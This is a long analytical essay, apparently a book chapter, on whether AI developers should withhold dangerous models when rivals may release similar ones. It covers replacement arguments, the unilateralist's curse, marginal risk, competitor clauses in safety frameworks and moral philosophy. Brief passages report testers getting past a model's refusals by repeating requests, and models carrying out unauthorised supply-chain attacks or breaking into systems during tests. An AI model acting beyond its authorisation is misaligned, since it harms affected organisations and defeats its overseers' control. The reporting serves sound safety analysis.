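Suppose N developers can each build a dangerous system, and each independently deploys it with probability p. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know the chance that at least one rival will deploy. If each of four rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of deploying, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Holding back then gives the developer a 66 per cent chance of keeping the system out of use, at least for the period these probabilities cover. If each rival had a 50 per cent chance of deploying, that figure would fall to about 6 per cent. The replacement argument, that someone else will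 deploy the system anyway, is strong when rivals are numerous or reckless. If even one rival is certain to deploy, the system will be used however careful the others are.

The calculation assumes that developers decide independently. If all five relied on the same test, and that test wrongly cleared the system one time in ten, they would all deploy or all hold back, and the chance of deployment would be 10 per cent instead of 41. Developers also influence one another. The release of ChatGPT hurried other companies, and a public decision to hold back could slow them down. If it lowered each of the other four developers' chance of deploying from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that any of them deployed would fall from 34 to 19 per cent.

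### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the public good would deploy dangerous systems too often if each relied on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of N agents can take a step that affects everyone. The true value of the step is V*, and each agent estimates it as V* + d, where d is a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. When V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. The chance that at least one agent acts is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

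Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly take the step 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. The agents are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia when the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859. He expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

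Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can pool their information, follow a majority vote, or act only when the step looks clearly beneficial. In one version of the model, if only one agent can act, it should take any step with a positive estimated value. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

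*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the unilateralist's curse affects only agents who act naively on their own impressions. An agent can avoid it by considering what to infer from the fact that its decision matters only if nobody else acts. Suppose beneficial and harmful releases are equally common, and three developers each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time which kind a release is. One developer favours the release. If the other two follow their own judgement and hold back, both must think the release harmful. Taking their views into account lowers the probability that the release is beneficial from 75 to 25 per cent, so the first developer should hold back as well.

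But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all hold back regardless of what they thought of the release, and nobody could learn anything about it from their restraint. The stable solution is for each developer that favours a release to go ahead only some of the time. With 15 developers of the same accuracy, each one in favour should go ahead about 15 per cent of the time. By the same formulas, the chance that somebody makes a harmful release falls from 99 to about 43 per cent, but a beneficial release has an 18 per cent chance of not being made. A majority vote would do much better than either approach.

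*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not show acting alone to be mostly harmful, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to the documents. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past institutions may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for this. The second reply gives little comfort about AI, because the customers and prestige gained from a new model encourage companies to release it.

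### Two developers or three

Suppose three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first one built has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later systems from causing a disaster. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, so the chance of disaster is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3 per cent. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 per cent, and with one it is 72 per cent.

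If one of the three developers withdraws, the chance of disaster falls by only 2.9 percentage points, even though each developer is equally likely to cause it. This drop is the withdrawing developer's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what the others already pose. It is a small part of the total, but it is still about a 1 in 35 chance of killing everyone.

The result depends on the risks being very high. If each of three developers independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, one developer's withdrawal would remove almost exactly a third of the total risk. Two developers would rarely both cause a disaster, so preventing one developer's disaster would usually mean that none happened.

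Withdrawing one system reduces the risk less when the systems share flaws. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one system may also be present in the others. If each developer's 1 per cent risk came entirely from a flaw they all shared, the risk would be the same with one developer as with three. The table below shows these cases and one in which half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw.

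| Assumption | Risk with two developers | Risk with three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance each of building the system, 10% chance that it is safe | 86.4% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |
| About 1% risk each, independent | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| About 1% risk each, half of it shared | 1.49% | 1.99% | 0.49 points |
| About 1% risk each, all of it shared | 1% | 1% | 0 |

A developer that is more careful than its rivals can also increase the danger by withdrawing. Suppose one of the three developers in the 80 per cent example had a 40 per cent chance of making its system safe, while the other two still had 10 per cent. The chance of disaster would be 79.4 per cent, and it would rise to 86.4 per cent if the careful developer left. This is a reason for careful companies to stay in the field, but as Karnofsky warned, a company can easily persuade itself that it is the careful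 one.

### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching it. Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers compared models using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They used a lenient standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations using resampled scores. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

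The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The index also leaves out models that closed developers have not released.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as a closed model from November 2025 on longer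 simulated attacks. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Other measurements show similar lags. The research group Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

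Averages can hide large differences between skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at hacking, but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks. A developer that withholds a model because of one exceptional skill may therefore delay others for longer than the averages suggest. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

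A replacement may do more harm than the withheld system would have done, because its safeguards may be weaker. The safeguards on the open-weight models that AISI examined did little to stop its testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. A long simulated attack with this model cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models.

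Developers can affect how quickly others catch up. Rivals can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can use the better model. A leak can let rivals catch up almost immediately. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first release.

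### What a delay is worth

Suppose a withheld system would have caused harm h each month, and a rival needs T months to deploy a similar one. By waiting, the developer averts at most hT of harm in that time. If people use the interval to build defences, they also avert some later harm, D. But the developer may cause a loss, L, by leaving the lead to a less careful rival. The net benefit of holding back is therefore at most hT + D − L, before subtracting what ordinary users lose by waiting.

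For example, suppose that criminals using a model would do $50 million of damage a month, and that a rival can release a similar model in four months. Holding the model back can prevent at most $200 million of damage before the rival's release. Suppose also that security teams' work during those months prevents another $120 million of damage later, and that the rival's weaker safeguards lead to $80 million of extra damage. Holding back is then worth up to $240 million. If the rival needed only two weeks, holding back would prevent at most $25 million of damage before the rival's release, and security teams' work might prevent only another $15 million later. With the same $80 million of extra damage, holding back would do at least $40 million more harm than good.

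The value of delaying a catastrophe depends on whether the world is becoming safer in the meantime. Suppose a system, once available, creates a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic each month until a vaccine factory opens a year from now. The total risk is 11.4 per cent if the system becomes available now and 7.7 per cent if it becomes available in four months. But if nobody starts building the factory until the system is available, people face the same 12 dangerous months four months later, which is how Larch's four months were wasted.

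### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. It withheld the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or produce abusive posts automatically, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release. Over nine months it released a second version, in May, and then versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights).

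*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Meanwhile, OpenAI studied the model's effects with outside partners. But it could not fully control the timing. In August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, before OpenAI released its largest version in November.

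OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" when it published the larger models, but this does not show that the staged release prevented misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, or OpenAI may have missed the people misusing it. The copy makes it more likely that the danger was small, since anyone had been able to download a model of that size for more than two months. The nine months were still useful for research, and an outside group could make such intervals more useful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

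### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, gave access to a small group of organisations that build or protect important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that attackers could use the model to exploit software flaws, while defenders could use it to find and repair them. The independent software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, and noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

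The defenders found flaws quickly. After a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

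Repairing the flaws was slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model classified 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

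Anthropic expected many more repairs because the usual 90-day deadline had not passed, and thought it had probably missed some that maintainers had not announced. It also conceded that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. Checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so a longer delay would probably have helped defenders more than a model even better at finding them.

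OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily account for the difference. But Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 therefore came close to Mythos Preview on one test but did not clearly match it overall.

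On that test, Anthropic's lead in released models was barely longer than the two weeks maintainers needed, on average, to repair a serious flaw. But attackers did not necessarily gain the same ability on 23 April. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and begin after the attacker has entered the network. They also do not show how much help an ordinary customer could have got with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

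Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which announced wider access in August, described the restriction as having given defenders a "window of time". Defenders clearly used that time, but nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found, or how many attacks the repairs prevented. The figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from publicity about its model's abilities. Much of the benefit came from giving the model to defenders early, as in Karnofsky's defensive deployment. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, its partners could not have used it to find those flaws.

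A published repair can also help attackers until users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out how to exploit Firefox flaws by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. To benefit from a delay, defenders therefore have to get repairs onto people's computers quickly as well as write them.

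### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

A developer can release a model while withholding some of its abilities. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Ordinary customers could use the model for other work. The restriction delays attackers only until they bypass OpenAI's filters or another developer offers the same abilities without such filters. No public measurement shows when either will happen.

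Limiting what customers can ask for also does little to prevent harm that a model causes without being asked. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will install. A customer with no interest in hacking could set off such an attack by giving the model an unrelated task.

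OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the planned release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Nobody can observe what the model would have done if customers had used it, so the harm OpenAI prevented is unknown.

The replacement argument is weaker here than for a model that is dangerous because of its skills. A rival that builds an equally skilled hacking model gives criminals the same help, but a rival's model may be just as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra and still stay within the limits set for it. If only OpenAI's model has the fault, OpenAI removed a risk that nobody else would have recreated. But both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests earlier in the year, so the fault may come from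 training methods that several companies share. A competitor's next model could then have it too, and OpenAI's decision would protect people only until that model came out.

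## Whether other developers' conduct justifies deploying a risky system

A system's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from other systems, can look acceptable when the total risk does not. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance this year that somebody will use existing AI models to cause a disaster, and a new model would raise that chance by 0.1 percentage points, to 3.1 per cent. A developer that considers only the marginal risk may well release the model, while one that considers the total may conclude that nobody should be selling such models.

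Some AI companies' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which makes a company's safety duties depend on what its rivals do.

### What marginal risk measures

The term "marginal risk" became common in AI policy during the debate on open-weight models. Critics of these models often showed that a model could explain something dangerous, but didn't check whether a search engine could explain it just as well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences against it. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

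Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce. For most threats, they found the research too limited to support a conclusion. Their judgement about software flaws came two years before Claude Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence about current models.

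Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether withholding one product would change what people can do. Hong and colleagues measured it by comparing beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. If both groups do equally well, taking the models away does not reduce the danger those beginners pose.

The answer depends on the baseline, meaning what the assessor assumes people already have. Suppose a beginner's chance of making a pathogen is 1 in 10,000 with the internet alone, 2 in 10,000 with the models already on sale, and 2.1 in 10,000 with a new model. The new model more than doubles the chance compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only 5 per cent compared with the models already on sale. Both figures are correct, and a company can choose which to publish.

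Marginal risk is also a poor measure of what several developers do together. If three companies sell equally dangerous models and a user refused by one can go to another, removing any single model does not reduce the risk. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no marginal risk, although the three together are responsible for all the risk their models create.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

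Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, Anthropic's broader 2024 exception came with a promise to press the United States government to regulate the danger.

The current version works in the opposite direction. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three scenarios:

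| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
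| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The two duties to delay therefore do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a weapon. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

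The scenarios also leave out a likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all within a few months of building a highly capable model, and two of the rivals are careful but the third is not. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and not all its competitors are careful. If the leading developers stay as close together as Amodei says they are, this could be the normal case. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

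The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these judgements, with approval from the board and the trust where marginal risk plays a major part. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, its Risk Report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its assessment, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Readers would learn that Anthropic thought the industry's risk was high, which few companies would volunteer, but the requirement applies only if Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

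### OpenAI's permission to adjust

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the competitor clause explicitly allows the company to lower its safeguards. OpenAI may do so if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a system with one of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, such as hacking, without comparable safeguards. The permission covers only that capability, and it has three conditions:

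- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It announces publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, taking into account what other companies have deployed. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

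Because the clause requires a company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, two companies that both had it could not keep undercutting each other. However, the most careless developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and the worst developer scored 20, a company at 90 could drop to 21, unless this meaningfully increased the overall risk.

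OpenAI must also wait until a rival has acted, so it cannot justify a release by predicting that someone else would have made it. Anthropic's duties depend partly on forecasts of what competitors will soon build, so it could be released from a duty to delay because of a rival model that never appears. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, the first to reach a dangerous capability could not cite a competitor's release to justify its own.

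Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California's law and the European Union's code of practice, says that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. That rule has no exception for a careless rival, though OpenAI still judges what is acceptable.

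### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) warns that some of the company's safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is the premise of a competitor clause, but the warning does not specify any event that would let the company lower a safeguard, or any disclosure if it did.

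The argument that a safeguard is pointless if rivals lack it is strongest for protection against theft. A thief who wants a powerful model can steal it from whichever company guards its weights worst, so one company's expensive security may only send the thief elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a collective-action problem and urged developers to cooperate on common security standards. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Outsiders therefore might not notice if Google DeepMind decided that a safeguard was pointless because its rivals lacked it.

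Meta's framework depends on rivals in a less obvious way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Meta as setting its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But "uniquely" could mean compared with older tools or with everything available, including other companies' models. On the second reading, a rival's release could bring Meta's model back under the threshold. The definition would then work like a competitor clause, except that Meta would not have to confirm that a trigger had been met or announce anything.

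The European code of practice requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk. In the passage METR quotes, they must base the tiers on a model's capabilities, and may add its behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A tier based only on capabilities stays the same when a competitor releases a similar model. A company that adds risk estimates might be able to take competitors' models into account, since the passage does not specify a baseline for those estimates.

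Several companies prevent this drift in their thresholds for biological weapons by fixing the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps beginners compared with the tools available in 2021. METR quotes Google DeepMind as using a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon gives the best models of 2023 as an example. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous model counts as dangerous even after similar models have come out. Anthropic and OpenAI can still use a competitor clause to decide how to respond to that danger.

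### The case for competitor clauses

Anthropic's main argument for its clauses is that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that stopped would lose access to the most advanced models, and with it much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

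A developer that continues adds risk through its own systems and removes risk by staying among the leading developers, for example by inventing a safeguard that others adopt. Continuing makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose a company's systems add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe over the next two years, and its research and example remove 0.3. It should pause, even if every competitor is more careless. If its research and example remove 0.8 points instead, pausing would increase the risk.

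A company can measure m imperfectly with tests. It has almost no way to measure s, because nobody can observe how policy or research would have developed without the company. The same people estimate both numbers, and they usually want to continue. GovAI noted that Anthropic's old escape clause gave the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new clauses do not remove this incentive, but the board's approval and the published comparison make it harder for the company to act on it quietly.

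A pause is also usually less drastic than the argument implies. A company that delays its newest model can still sell the previous one, study the new one in secure conditions and talk to governments. It loses s only if it stays behind so long that its research no longer applies to its rivals' systems. It would probably lose very little of s in a two-month delay, but might lose nearly all of it in a three-year one.

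The pauses of 2026 are a partial test of whether a developer that stops work loses its position to competitors. OpenAI said that it had suspended training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. Anthropic announced its own delays two months later. Neither company lost its place among the leading developers in that time, so a large company can withstand a short pause. But both pauses were too brief and too limited to show what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year.

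Competitor clauses can also be defended as more honest. GovAI thought the old rule left Anthropic three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause while claiming that the added risk was small, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, because it considered openness about real constraints better than a promise the company would not keep.

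### Other people's recklessness

Critics of marginal risk object that one person's recklessness does not excuse another's. Suppose a chemical plant near a town has a 1 per cent chance of exploding each year, and a second company opens an equally dangerous plant next door. The second owner cannot defend the plant by pointing to the first, because residents now face a 1.99 per cent yearly risk of an explosion instead of 1 per cent.

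A correct calculation of marginal risk supports the critics here, because the two dangers are independent and the second plant adds 0.99 points. Marginal risk is much smaller than a system's own risk only when the harms overlap, as they do when a criminal can use one model in place of another. Selling the tenth such model may therefore add little risk, but an AI system that might escape its developer's control adds its own chance of escaping.

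Competitor clauses could reflect this difference by applying only to misuse. But OpenAI's clause also covers AI self-improvement, which includes risks to human control of the system. Anthropic's duties to delay begin at the threshold for automated research, where the company also worries about models acquiring dangerous goals. For these dangers, a competitor's carelessness is a weak reason to go ahead unless the competitor's systems have the same flaws or the careful company can help make those systems safer.

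Even a small share of a very large danger can be unacceptable. Few regulators would let an ordinary company take a 1 in 200 risk of causing a catastrophe just because nine others were doing the same.

Defenders reply that their taking part reduces the total risk. This is a different claim from the usual one about marginal risk, which is that a model adds little, and it needs different evidence. A company can support the usual claim by pointing to similar models already on sale, but to support the claim that it makes other developers safer, it needs to show that they have become safer because of its presence.

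### The effect on cooperation

Competitor clauses may also discourage the cooperation that could solve the problem. Two companies might each be willing to hold back if the other did. But if each sees the other preparing a release, both can invoke their clauses and go ahead, truthfully saying that they were responding to a competitor. Their promises would allow this outcome as well as the one in which each expects the other to wait and neither releases its system.

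Defenders can answer that a conditional promise also gives rivals a reason to be careful. Anthropic promises to match the safeguards of careful competitors, so a competitor that improves its safeguards can oblige Anthropic to do the same. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards from elsewhere because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

The weakness of Anthropic's promise is that it requires a delay only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four will is only 24 per cent (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). One careless or secretive company therefore releases Anthropic from the duty to delay. A promise to match the three most careful competitors, for example, would be more demanding, but Anthropic could then fall behind the fourth.

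A pause might also help by persuading others to act. GovAI argued that a company that stopped would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, which might lead governments to intervene. A company that called the risk unacceptable in its Risk Report and then justified deployment would not produce the same reaction. A calculation that treats rivals' and governments' behaviour as fixed omits this benefit.

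There is less disagreement about the remedy than about the clauses. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. РБК-Україна reported that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. GovAI argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it has.

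### The rising baseline

Repeated small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets a developer release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10 per cent. If the risk starts at r₀ and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is r₀ × 1.1ⁿ. If r₀ is 1 per cent, the risk is about 1.8 per cent after six releases, 3.1 per cent after 12 and 9.8 per cent after 24. Six companies that each release a new model every three months would make 24 releases in a year.

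Every developer in this example obeys the rule, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A developer could also divide a large increase in risk into smaller steps. A model that added 21 per cent to the existing risk would break the rule, but two successive models that each added 10 per cent would comply and have the same effect (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

The total risk depends heavily on the baseline. If each release could add only 10 per cent of the original risk, or 0.1 percentage points, 24 releases would bring the total to 3.4 per cent. If regulators instead set a ceiling of 10 per cent above the original risk for all releases together, the total could not exceed 1.1 per cent. The companies would then have to agree on who could use the last part of the allowance, or a regulator would have to divide it among them.

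Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can reply that the calculation leaves out improvements in defence. If better software security, DNA screening and similar measures reduced the total risk by 5 per cent after each release, 24 releases would raise it from 1 to about 2.9 per cent. If they reduced it by 10 per cent each time, the risk would fall to about 0.8 per cent. Some models contribute to these defences, as Mythos Preview did when Anthropic gave it to software companies. A new release may also replace an older, more dangerous model, but not if the older model is open-weight, because people keep their copies.

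No company has adopted the 10 per cent rule, but it illustrates what could go wrong with marginal risk in general. Fixed baselines address part of the problem, because a company that compares its models with the tools of 2021 will notice that the danger has grown, but they do not limit the total risk. Anthropic's policy would allow it to report that the industry's risk was 3 per cent one year and 9 per cent the next, and to go ahead both times because its own share was small.

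### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long debated whether someone may do harm because another person would do it anyway. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue it with more enthusiasm. George has almost the same reason to accept the job as a careful AI developer has to keep competing.

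Williams thought it too simple to conclude that George must take the job because the outcome would be slightly better. A person is specially responsible for what he does himself, and taking the job would require George to act against convictions central to his life. The objection applies less directly to a company, which has no conscience apart from those of its staff. But its employees may reasonably refuse to build something they think could kill people, even if they expect someone else to build it.

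Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, was more sympathetic to judging such choices by their consequences. He accepted that the argument from replacement can succeed, but thought people often used it without counting side effects, such as encouraging others by their example. He also criticised the related excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. At first each bandit takes one bowl. Later each takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers end up just as hungry.

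Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when that share is too small to notice on its own. The same reasoning applies to a series of AI releases that each add too little risk to measure. A company should not treat its contribution as zero merely because its tests cannot detect it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, but Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, three companies selling interchangeable dangerous models cannot all escape blame by citing the others' conduct. The principle is less helpful to a company that is deciding what to do next and knows the other two will not stop.

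Parfit thought that people should consider replacement when they choose whom to help. If it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in, one of the four should leave and save ten people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI company that discounts the harm it does because others would do it anyway must also discount the good that others would do. If competitors would soon sell a similar model to the same hospitals, the company's release adds little medical benefit. Many of its safety researchers could also find work elsewhere, though perhaps with less freedom or worse equipment.

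For the argument from replacement to justify a release, several conditions have to hold together:

- Somebody else is nearly certain to release a similar system.
- That system would do at least as much harm, and do it about as soon.
- The developer's own release would not make others faster or less careful.
- The release would do enough good that competitors would not do anyway to outweigh any harm it adds.

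The argument can also succeed in part. Suppose a release would lead to 100 deaths, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor's model would otherwise cause the same deaths at the same time. The release then adds 20 expected deaths, for which the developer has no excuse on any of these views. People who agree with Williams or Parfit might hold it responsible for more than 20, because they think an agent can be responsible for more than the difference it makes.

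When Larch withdrew its model in June, it could only guess that a competitor would publish something similar, and leaving the model on sale might have encouraged others to hurry. By October a similar model was available. Larch now has a better case for bringing back its own model with strong filters, since anyone determined to misuse such a system can already do so without Larch. It would still need to ask how many people would misuse a model that is easy to access but wouldn't bother to install one themselves.

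## Why developers may race even when each would prefer caution

Larch and the competitor that published its model in October might both have preferred that nobody deploy such a model, but each controlled only its own decision. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when two such companies will hold back and when they will race.

### Two games

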